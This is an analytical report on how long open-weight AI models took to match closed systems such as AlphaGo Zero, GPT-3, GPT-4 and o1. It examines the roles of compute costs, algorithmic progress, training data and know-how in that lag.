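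### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go without studying any human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind described the method but released neither code nor weights.

AlphaGo Zero's network estimates the chance of winning from a position and which moves are promising. A search program explores those moves several turns ahead and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. AlphaGo Zero plays millions of games against itself this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network then makes the search stronger in the next round of games.

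Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer, released code for an open version, Leela Zero, within a week or so of the paper. The code was little use to players at first because the network still had to learn from self-play. Volunteers spent months running the games on their own computers.

Facebook's researchers moved faster, releasing ELF OpenGo with weights and code on 2 May 2018, six and a half months after DeepMind's paper. *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) reports that the program won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players, who had unlimited time to think while it took 50 seconds a move on one GPU. It also beat Leela Zero in 198 of 200 games. The researchers had first announced 200 wins out of 200, but corrected this a day later after discovering that Leela Zero had been playing with less time.

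These games show that ELF OpenGo was better than any human, but not that it equalled AlphaGo Zero. The best professionals lose almost every game to either program, so games against them can't show which is stronger, and AlphaGo Zero was not available to play. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls its later model "arguably comparable" to the smaller of AlphaGo Zero's two networks, which DeepMind trained for three days. It doesn't claim to match the larger one, which DeepMind trained for 40 days.

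Chess allowed a better test because strong conventional chess programs already existed, as *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) points out. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, had beaten one of these, Stockfish, by 155 wins to 6 in 1,000 games. Volunteers built an open version, Leela Chess Zero, which was as strong as the best conventional programs by February 2019, 14 months after DeepMind's first AlphaZero paper. That does not quite amount to matching AlphaZero, which had been clearly ahead of Stockfish.

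Another weakness of Facebook's May 2018 model was that nobody could repeat its training run, because the team had changed the training code partway through. In February 2019, 16 months after DeepMind's paper, Facebook published a new model with all the code and 20 million self-play games.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that Facebook's ELF OpenGo run took 2,000 GPUs about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go had used about 41 years of computing time on Google's own chips. Wu's program, KataGo, overtook ELF OpenGo after only 1.4 GPU-years of training. A team that waited for better methods could have had a superhuman Go program with about a fiftieth of Facebook's computing.

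### DALL-E 2

OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, on 6 April 2022. It published a paper on the method but kept the weights and training images private. Stability AI, a London start-up, released the weights of a similar program, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August, four and a half months later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model as a hosted service. Measuring the lag to the leak would shorten it by days at most.

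Researchers at LMU Munich and elsewhere had published Stable Diffusion's basic design in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 existed, so the lag of four and a half months isn't the time it took to copy DALL-E 2. Both programs use diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does, but Stable Diffusion does most of its processing on a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computing. Its training used roughly 150,000 A100 hours, about three times as many as OpenFold's.

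The evidence that Stable Diffusion equalled DALL-E 2 is also weaker than in the other cases. Many people found it good enough to use and build on, but its release date shows only when they could download a program that did the same job, not whether its pictures were as good or followed the descriptions as closely. Stable Diffusion was more useful for some research, however. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told TIME that critics could search the training data of its second version for bias and copyrighted work, which was impossible with DALL-E.

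### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 without disclosing its size, architecture or training compute. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, and Epoch AI concluded that it matched the first version of GPT-4 after about 16 months, TIME reported that November. Epoch AI compared leading models on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning.

SemiAnalysis also used the release of Llama 3.1 405B as the end of its 19.7-month lag for GPT-3.5. That lag is longer than the one for GPT-4 only because ChatGPT came out three and a half months before GPT-4. If Llama 3.1 405B was as good as GPT-4, it must have been well past GPT-3.5, which is further evidence that an earlier open model had already matched GPT-3.5.

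OpenAI had released two newer versions, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, by the time Meta matched the original GPT-4. Cloutier and colleagues count GPT-4o as matched in December 2024 by DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The lag was seven and a half months, compared with 16 months for GPT-4. But they note that OpenAI had built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. Open developers needed a smaller improvement to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so the drop in lag probably overstates how much faster they had become.

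Matching GPT-4 was expensive. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, more than 100 times GPT-3's total.

### o1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was the first widely available reasoning model, a language model trained to work through a problem before answering. Given a hard mathematics question, a reasoning model writes out thousands of tokens of working, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, whereas an ordinary chatbot may start on the answer at once.

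OpenAI said it trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It also said that accuracy rose with more training and with more time to work on each answer. It did not publish the algorithm, and it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text.

DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, along with a paper on how it was trained. The team started from the base version of DeepSeek V3. For each problem in mathematics or programming, the model wrote a group of attempted solutions. A simple program checked them and gave each a reward, essentially 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

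advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to write an example solution or mark individual steps. The model learned to write longer reasoning because that led to more correct answers.

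DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It reasoned well, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, the team therefore fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning, then added more fine-tuning and another round of reinforcement learning.

Whether R1 matched o1 depends on how they are compared. Counting benchmark thresholds, as in the first section, gives a lag of 4.3 months, but it covers only the scores that R1 reached. Cloutier and colleagues averaged several benchmarks, including competition mathematics and very hard academic questions, and found R1 12.1 points behind at its release. An updated version, R1-0528, closed that gap in May 2025, which makes the lag 8.5 months.

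The composite is the better guide to when a user could switch from o1 to an open model without losing much, at least on this kind of problem. The threshold count better shows how soon someone outside OpenAI had worked out how to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek clearly had by January 2025, and the next four months went into improving the result. The lag also depends on the start date. OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, so the lag was only a month and a half for any score that this version reached first and R1 then equalled.

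R1 also took less compute to train than o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and, speculatively, 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

### The cases side by side

The table gives two lags for o1 and one for every other system, usually the best supported. The costs are for training the open model and leave out most failed runs, staff and data preparation. Their units differ because developers report costs differently.

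| Closed system and start of clock | Open model and end of clock | Lag in months | What outsiders knew | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, paper, October 2017 | ELF OpenGo, May 2018 (superhuman, not shown to be equal) | 6.5 | Method | 74 GPU-years for the 2019 run |
| GPT-2, announcement, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 | Method and smaller models | About $50,000 |
| GPT-3, paper, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 (weights on request) | 23 | Method | About 800,000 A100 hours |
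| AlphaFold 2, conference, November 2020 | OpenFold, June 2022 | 19 | Outline, then method, code and weights from July 2021 | About 50,000 A100 hours |
| DALL-E 2, announcement, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 (similar use, quality not shown to be equal) | 4.5 | Method | About 150,000 A100 hours |
| GPT-3.5, ChatGPT launch, November 2022 | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 (Arena votes) | 12 | Outline of the tuning | Not disclosed |
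| GPT-4, launch, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 | Almost nothing | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| AlphaFold 3, paper, May 2024 | Boltz-1, November 2024 (close, but weaker on antibodies) | 6.5 | Method, without code | About a quarter of AlphaFold 3's compute |
| o1, preview release, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 (thresholds), or R1-0528, May 2025 (composite) | 4.3 or 8.5 | General approach | About 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 |
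| IsoDDE, announcement, February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026 (near match on antibodies only) | 5 | Results only | About 414,000 GPU hours |

### What the table leaves out

The table includes only closed systems that have an open match, which makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. Suppose that, of ten closed systems, five gain an open equivalent after six months and five still have none after two years. The average lag of the matched systems is six months, but half of the ten had no match within a year. A fair table would track every important closed system from the day of its release and list the unmatched ones as "more than 24 months".

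The original AlphaGo shows how much the measured lag depends on which system is chosen. DeepMind published it in January 2016, and according to Tanksley and Wunsch, attempts to replicate it "went nowhere" because the hundreds of thousands of expert games it had learned from were hard to get. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, needed no human games, so people copied it instead. ELF OpenGo was probably stronger than the original AlphaGo as well. Measuring from AlphaGo rather than AlphaGo Zero would therefore give a lag of about 27 months instead of 6.5, with ELF OpenGo as the open program in both cases.

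In other cases nobody tried. DeepMind kept its language model Gopher closed, but no open project seems to have tried to copy it, and later open models overtook it. A system may go unmatched because it is very hard to reproduce, or because nobody with the money to reproduce it is interested. Famous systems attract more imitators and more case studies, which is another reason the table probably has too many short lags.

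Private copies bias the table in the opposite direction. It omits groups that replicated GPT-2 without releasing their copies, and companies that had models as good as GPT-3 long before OPT-175B. The lags may therefore overstate how long a developer has before competitors match its model. They are more likely to understate how long it will take before the public can download an equivalent of a newly released closed model.

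## How much of the lag was the cost of compute?

The cost of training can't by itself explain how long these models took to match. GPT-3 took the longest, at 23 months, and training it took far more compute than training AlphaFold 2 or GPT-2. But Meta used more than 100 times GPT-3's compute to match GPT-4 and finished after 16 months, and DeepSeek used about 13 times GPT-3's compute to match o1 in less than nine months. The lag also depends on how fast the cost of training falls and how much less the follower can spend than the leader did.

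### GPT-3's compute and AlphaFold 2's

For each token, a language model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, which adds another four. The total is therefore

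training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula doesn't work for AlphaFold 2, which uses each parameter many times on a single protein, but we can calculate an upper limit on its training compute from DeepMind's hardware. Each of the 128 cores could do at most about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, so the 11-day run used no more than about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used at least 40 times as much. The ratio is probably closer to 100, because chips rarely reach even half their top speed during training.

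### Why OPT-175B was cheaper than GPT-3

Cottier estimated what OpenAI and Meta each spent on computing. The brackets give his 90% confidence intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |

The cost of the final training run fell by a factor of about seven in two years. Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 is the weaker of the two behind that figure. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites an earlier estimate of at least $4.6 million, just below his range. If the errors in Cottier's two estimates are independent, the cost fell by a factor of between 3 and 20.

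By these figures, Meta paid about $2 per GPU hour. At that price, OpenFold's 50,000 GPU hours would have cost roughly $100,000, so the price of the training run can hardly explain the delay in matching AlphaFold 2.

Almost all of Meta's saving came from better chips. Training OPT-175B took about 4 × 10²³ operations, judging by the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. That is slightly more than GPT-3 needed, so Meta saved money by paying less for each operation. OpenAI had used 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, and Cottier says the A100s Meta used can be up to six times as efficient.

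That was an unusually large jump. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar normally grows about 1.3-fold a year, and Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. Chips with built-in support for less precise numbers can exceed that trend, because neural networks don't need many decimal places.

If the new chips were six times as efficient, everything else, including software that keeps the chips busier, accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. Open training software probably saved more on staff than on compute. Cottier estimates that the core team was 25 people for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT-175B.

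### The Chinchilla result

Meta had already finished training OPT-175B when DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* in March 2022, so the further saving it made possible came too late for that model. To find out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text, DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

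Developers had been following a rule, published by OpenAI in 2020, that with ten times as much compute they should make a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, compared with the 1.7 used for GPT-3.

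To test the finding, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher than Gopher. It also beat GPT-3, but that comparison is less informative because Chinchilla used nearly twice GPT-3's compute.

Cottier calculated a threefold saving from DeepMind's rule. Combined with the cheaper chips, that would have cut the cost of matching GPT-3 by a factor of about 21 in two years.

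Google had already reduced training compute in another way with GLaM, a model that has seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only some of them for each token. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that GLaM beat GPT-3 18 months later with 2.8 times less chip time. Matching GPT-3 rather than beating it would have taken half that chip time. So even in early 2022, copying GPT-3, as Meta did, was not the cheapest way to match it.

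### A simple model of the lag

Suppose a leader spends B dollars on training a model, and the cost of training an equally good one then falls by a factor f each year. After t years it costs B / fᵗ. A follower with a budget of B / k can afford it once fᵗ = k, so the lag in years is

t = ln k / ln f.

If the cost of compute falls sevenfold in two years, it falls by a factor of f ≈ 2.6 each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget then has to wait ln 10 / ln 2.6, or about 2.4 years. The wait is 4.2 years if the cost fell only threefold over the two years, and 1.5 years if it fell twentyfold.

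Other evidence gives similar values of f. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), puts the cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000 in 2019. By January 2026 he could beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, so the cost had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. Pilz and colleagues note that the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price after two years, a fall by a factor of 3.2 each year.

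With values like these, a follower on a tenth of the budget can't catch up in a few months. A four-month lag would need f = 10³, or 1,000. DeepSeek's R1 is close to this case, since it used roughly a tenth of o1's estimated training compute. For cheaper computing to explain R1's 4.3-month lag on benchmark thresholds, the cost would have had to fall by a factor of about 600 a year. To explain the 8.5-month lag on SemiAnalysis's composite, it would have had to fall by a factor of 26 a year.

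### How fast do algorithms improve?

Whether a factor of 26 a year is plausible depends mostly on algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers usually include improvements in training data in this measure. The standard estimate is a factor of about 3 a year, from an Epoch AI study of language models released between 2012 and 2023.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other sources that roughly agree, including a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The third source, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), studies the cost of running a finished model rather than training one. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with algorithms responsible for about a factor of 3. Lower running costs help users,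 but a follower can't work out the cost of training directly from them.

Newer studies of training give higher and less certain figures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about one point apart. They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Meta had trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same recipe, so differences within a generation show what compute alone does. On average, capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among leading models, capability at fixed compute rose by 0.297 points a year. The yearly saving is therefore

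e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times.

The answer depends heavily on which Llama generation is used for the first number. The first two generations give factors of 5 and 4 per year, while Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper looks directly at models that match the performance of earlier ones. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, it tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach that score, using models from 2023 to 2025. That compute fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of about 60. Individual results ranged from 2 to 30,000, so the paper's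 final estimate is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Readers on LessWrong raised several objections to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Developers may have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks, and some test questions may have leaked into the training data. Reasoning models also do more of their computing when answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. One reader also argued that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used a lot of compute for their ability. Removing both lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, and the reader withdrew the claim.

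Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The table combines some of the estimates with a chip improvement rate of 1.3x a year, and gives the lag in months for followers with different budgets.

| Basis for the estimate | Yearly fall in cost | A third of the leader's budget | A tenth | A hundredth |
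|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to OPT-175B | 2.6 times | 14 | 29 | 58 |
| Standard estimate for algorithms (3 times) | 3.9 times | 10 | 20 | 41 |
| Epoch AI's best guess (10 times) | 13 times | 5 | 11 | 22 |
| MIRI's highest figure (60 times) | 78 times | 3 | 6 | 13 |

Even in the bottom row, a follower with a tenth of the budget would need more than four months to catch up, though it could do so in 8.5. That row is also the weakest evidence about compute, because MIRI's figures come from observing followers catch up. The figures therefore include every advantage a follower has, such as training on a stronger model's outputs or knowing that a result is possible, so using them to explain short lags is partly circular.

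The savings may also differ between large and small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested many improvements made since 2012 and found that most saved little compute. Two changes accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain (on a logarithmic scale), and both save more as training runs get larger. These were the transformer (the network design behind GPT-3) and DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between parameters and text. The paper estimates that the rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at a typical 2023 scale, close to Cottier's figure of 3 for GPT-3.

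Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than those with small budgets. A university group working at small scale may therefore see costs fall more slowly than the table suggests. The evidence is thin because their largest test model had only 29 million parameters and, as Epoch AI points out, they extrapolated the results to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

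### Budgets and timing

The formula assumes that followers wait only because they can't afford to train. Meta could afford to match GPT-4, and its 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP was probably at least as much as OpenAI had used. Pilz and colleagues describe GPT-4 as the first training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula gives no lag when budgets are equal, but Meta took 16 months. Meta could also have afforded to train an equivalent of GPT-3 in 2020. The formula fits EleutherAI better, because it had a capable team but was short of chips.

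Another assumption is that the follower's budget stays fixed, which makes the predicted lags too long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about 5 times a year. If the follower spends more each year too, by a factor g, the lag becomes

t = ln k / (ln f + ln g).

If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, it stays at a tenth of the leader's. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the follower's capabilities then grow as if its compute were rising 15-fold a year, and the lag is about 10 months. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold for algorithms, the lag is 7 months. R1's 8.5-month lag falls between these figures, so growing budgets could account for much of it. They still would not explain a lag as short as 4.3 months, even if algorithms improved 60-fold a year.

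These lags leave out training time, which Epoch AI suggests is typically three months. A follower that catches up in 8.5 months would then need to be able to afford the run after 5.5 months, which would require a combined improvement of about 150 times a year.

DeepSeek avoided most of this wait because it had a head start when o1 appeared. Most of R1's compute went into its base model, V3, which would have been useful to the company even if o1 had never existed. Turning V3 into a reasoning model took comparatively little extra computing. A lag can therefore be much shorter than the formula suggests when the follower has already done most of the computing.

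Budgets also cover much more than the final run. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about four times as much on all its computing for GPT-3 as on the final run. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta's LLaMA project used 2,048 A100s for about five months. That is roughly nine times the GPU hours of OPT-175B's final run, though the project produced models of several sizes. Using Cottier's total costs instead of his final-run costs hardly changes the result. The totals fell eightfold in two years, and at that rate a developer with a tenth of the budget would wait 2.2 years.

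A follower that can skip experiments can put more of its total spending into the final run, which shortens its wait. If a leader spends $100 million, including $25 million on the final run, a follower with $10 million who already knows what works might put $8 million into its own final run. Its final-run budget is then about a third of the leader's, and at f = 2.6 its wait falls from 29 months to 14. In practice, followers still have to experiment. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

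### Why cheaper computing doesn't remove the leader's advantage

Falling costs help the leading company as well as its followers. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less each year, so more groups can reach it. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance each year. A university may be able to train last year's best model more cheaply, but the leader can use the same improvements to build a better one. In their account, abilities spread steadily while the largest investors keep reaching new ones first.

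Leaders can also widen the gap. They have increased their spending faster than others, they hire researchers who find new methods first, and some design their own chips. They also publish less than they used to, so followers don't get every improvement right away. Pilz and colleagues' argument is mainly theoretical, and their diagrams don't show how large the two effects are.

The leader's advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have had little room to improve since. AlphaFold 2 was also near a ceiling on many single proteins, because its errors were about as small as those of laboratory measurements, so OpenFold could catch up and stay level on that task. GPT-3 was far from a ceiling, so OpenAI had room to move ahead again.

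In April 2026, Epoch AI applied similar reasoning to current companies. It reported that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and asked whether companies with so much less compute could compete by using it more efficiently. A more efficient technique helps a smaller company catch up only if it helps that company more than the larger one.

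Epoch AI thinks labs with less compute probably don't make up for it by inventing better methods. A shortage of chips may push researchers to take risks on more efficient designs, but testing an idea at large scale takes a lot of compute. The richest companies also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models.

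Copying is more promising, as AlphaFold 2 and o1 show. But the leader keeps improving while the follower trains its copy, and can also copy the follower's ideas, especially if the follower publishes them. Epoch AI thinks training on a stronger model's outputs helps smaller companies most, and guesses that it makes up for only part of a tenfold gap in compute. It concludes that such companies probably can't compete fully at the frontier, but says the evidence is limited and a breakthrough could change that conclusion.

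This conclusion is compatible with short lags. In the formula with growing budgets, a follower that always has a tenth of the leader's compute stays about the same number of months behind. It matches each of the leader's models in turn but never takes the lead. Epoch AI found roughly this pattern when it compared open models with the frontier on its capability index. Compute therefore seems to predict who leads better than it predicts how quickly an open model will match a particular model.

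## How much was missing data or missing know-how?

Meta could afford to train a model to match GPT-4 but still took 16 months to do so, so something besides the price of compute must have held it back. Followers may lack the data a closed model learned from, or may not know how its developer built it. In these cases, missing data usually delayed followers by weeks or months. The effect of missing know-how is harder to measure, and the amount a developer disclosed was a poor predictor of how fast others caught up.

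### Protein structures and web text

Every group that copied AlphaFold could download the measured structures from the Protein Data Bank. They lacked only processed inputs, such as the alignments in OpenProteinSet and the predicted structures used for self-distillation. These can be expensive (OpenFold3's dataset cost roughly $15 million), but a group with enough chips can compute them itself, so the obstacle was largely a shortage of compute.

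GPT-3's text also came mostly from public sources, but OpenAI didn't release the collection. EleutherAI, in a history of its first year, complains that OpenAI was "stingy with details" about it. EleutherAI's volunteers therefore assembled their own collection. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes 825 gibibytes (about 886 gigabytes) of mostly English text from 22 datasets, 14 of which the team created.

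| Source | Share of the training text, % |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 18.1 |
| PubMed Central, biomedical articles | 14.4 |
| Books3 | 12.1 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 10.0 |
| Preprints, mainly in mathematics, computer science and physics | 9.0 |
| Computer code from GitHub | 7.6 |
| US court opinions | 6.1 |
| Stack Exchange, questions and answers | 5.1 |
| 14 others, including Wikipedia and patents | 17.6 |

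For the Common Crawl pages, the volunteers copied OpenAI's filtering method. They trained a program to tell ordinary pages from ones that Reddit users had recommended, then kept the pages that most resembled the recommended ones. They had split the archive's files into 3,679 chunks and needed only 22, so raw text was not scarce.

Nobody outside OpenAI could compare the Pile with GPT-3's training text, but GPT-J provides an indirect test. EleutherAI trained this 6-billion-parameter model on the Pile and released it in June 2021. By the group's account, it performed about as well as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Public text and volunteers' skills were therefore enough to match GPT-3 at that size within about 13 months of the GPT-3 paper.

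The Pile took months of unpaid work. EleutherAI formed in July 2020 and published the Pile on New Year's Day 2021. The paper has 12 authors. One of them, a web developer, recalls spending a month collecting and processing data.

In his study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimates that producing GPT-3's raw dataset cost about $660,000 (90% interval $270,000 to $1.3 million), not counting the work of cleaning the text. An average project to build a similar model spent about 31 times as much on computing. Cottier also estimates that the lack of a large enough dataset and of code to process one delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by four weeks (one to ten weeks). The delay was shorter than the time it took to build the Pile, presumably because other volunteers were writing the training software meanwhile.

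The Pile was public 16 months before Meta published OPT-175B, which was partly trained on it, so a lack of text can't explain much of the 23 months open models took to match GPT-3.

Getting permission to use the text was a bigger problem than finding it. Books3, which made up about an eighth of the Pile, came from a private file-sharing site. Developers of a fully open model need data that others may legally reuse. EleutherAI has since built another collection, the Common Pile, from openly licensed text.

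### Instructions and ratings for chatbots

GPT-3.5 depended on data that nobody could collect from the web. OpenAI paid contractors to write and rank answers, and it did not release the results. Most open instruction datasets available in early 2023 contained answers written by other language models.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, set out to collect human answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers took part. Some wrote requests, others replied as if they were the chatbot, and others rated the messages and ranked competing replies. The published set has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. About 70,000 of the messages are replies in the chatbot's role, whereas OpenAI had example answers for about 13,000 prompts when it trained InstructGPT.

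The larger dataset did not produce a model equal to GPT-3.5. The table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with three models tuned on OpenAssistant's data. The chat rating works like the Arena's, and OpenAI Evals is a set of tests that OpenAI published. The last two columns are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Chat rating | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
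| Falcon 40B, fine-tuned on the top-ranked conversations | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA 30B, fine-tuned | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, also trained on the rankings | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The Falcon model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on the chat rating but solved only 9% of the programming tasks. Volunteers' conversations could evidently teach a model to chat, but they couldn't make up for a base model that was weak at programming.

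OpenAssistant's volunteers also ranked answers written by people, whereas OpenAI's contractors ranked answers from OpenAI's own model, which gave feedback on that model's habits. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this difference partly explains why training on the rankings helped less consistently than it had for OpenAI. If they are right, public rankings are only a partial substitute, and each developer has to collect new ones for its own model.

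OpenAssistant published a large set of human-written instructions in April 2023, about seven months before open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in the Arena. A shortage of such data may have accounted for some of the 12-month lag, but most of the lag came after that release. DeepSeek hardly faced this problem in matching o1, because it used a program to check R1's answers in mathematics and programming.

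### How methods spread

In all nine of Cottier's case studies, the developers published the network's architecture and the training settings, such as the learning rate. EleutherAI couldn't afford to search for good settings for a 20-billion-parameter model, so it based them on GPT-3's. Cottier estimates that this saved the group about a month (zero to three months). He also estimates that knowing all the settings saves 8% of the compute cost of replicating a model like GPT-3 (1% to 20%).

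Papers leave out much of the practical work. When CoreWeave's chips finally arrived, EleutherAI spent two weeks getting the network between them to work properly. EleutherAI recounts in a later history that the training run then crashed more than once because the volunteers forgot to clear space for saved copies of the model. A software bug made the finished model look worse than it was, and the group published the wrong conclusion before finding the bug.

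Developers can get some of this experience from open training software. Nvidia first published Megatron-LM in September 2019, and developers often combine it with Microsoft's DeepSpeed, which also makes large training runs more efficient. Sid Black, one of the main developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, found both frustrating to extend but was glad to have them. Aaron Gokaslan, who had copied GPT-2 as a student, later said that a high-school student could do the same with Megatron's code and enough money.

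Even so, no open program did everything a GPT-3 replication needed. Cottier's best guess is that this delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by two months (one to six months) and OPT-175B by two weeks (one to six weeks). Meta lost less time on OPT-175B because it had more engineers and experience. By July 2021 EleutherAI had code that it believed could train a model of GPT-3's size, but it lacked the GPUs to run it because of a worldwide shortage.

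Money can replace some expertise. Cottier estimates that a team with about $2 million for computing could have replicated GPT-3 only with the skills and hardware of the top three to seven AI companies. A team with about $10 million could have afforded failed runs and inefficient code, so it would have needed only about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training models of a billion parameters or more.

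Knowledge also moves when people change jobs. Epoch AI mentions researchers who left OpenAI for Mistral AI, which later matched GPT-3.5 in the Arena, and adds that gossip between laboratories spreads ideas. But people move from open projects to closed ones as well. Leo Gao, who led the work on the Pile, and Ben Wang, who announced GPT-J, both joined OpenAI. Others went to Stability AI or to Conjecture, which Connor Leahy founded. EleutherAI explains that it was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and asking them to work for free. The group nearly stopped work for several months in 2022. None of these sources measures how much staff moves shorten or lengthen a lag.

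The last channel requires no technical information. Once a company shows that something works, others know that their own efforts are likely to succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first one did.

GPT-3 probably had this effect on OpenAI's richest rivals. Cottier thinks Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model. They mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful and that language models improve so predictably as they get larger. Scaling laws are the formulas that describe this improvement. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have taken about six months (90% interval: 1 to 18 months) to discover either GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it.

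To get this figure, he first asked when people in the field would have expected a model with GPT-3's training compute. The average growth in compute pointed to a date 25 months after GPT-3's publication, the growth among unusually large models pointed to 2 months, and one researcher's opinion suggested 12. He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

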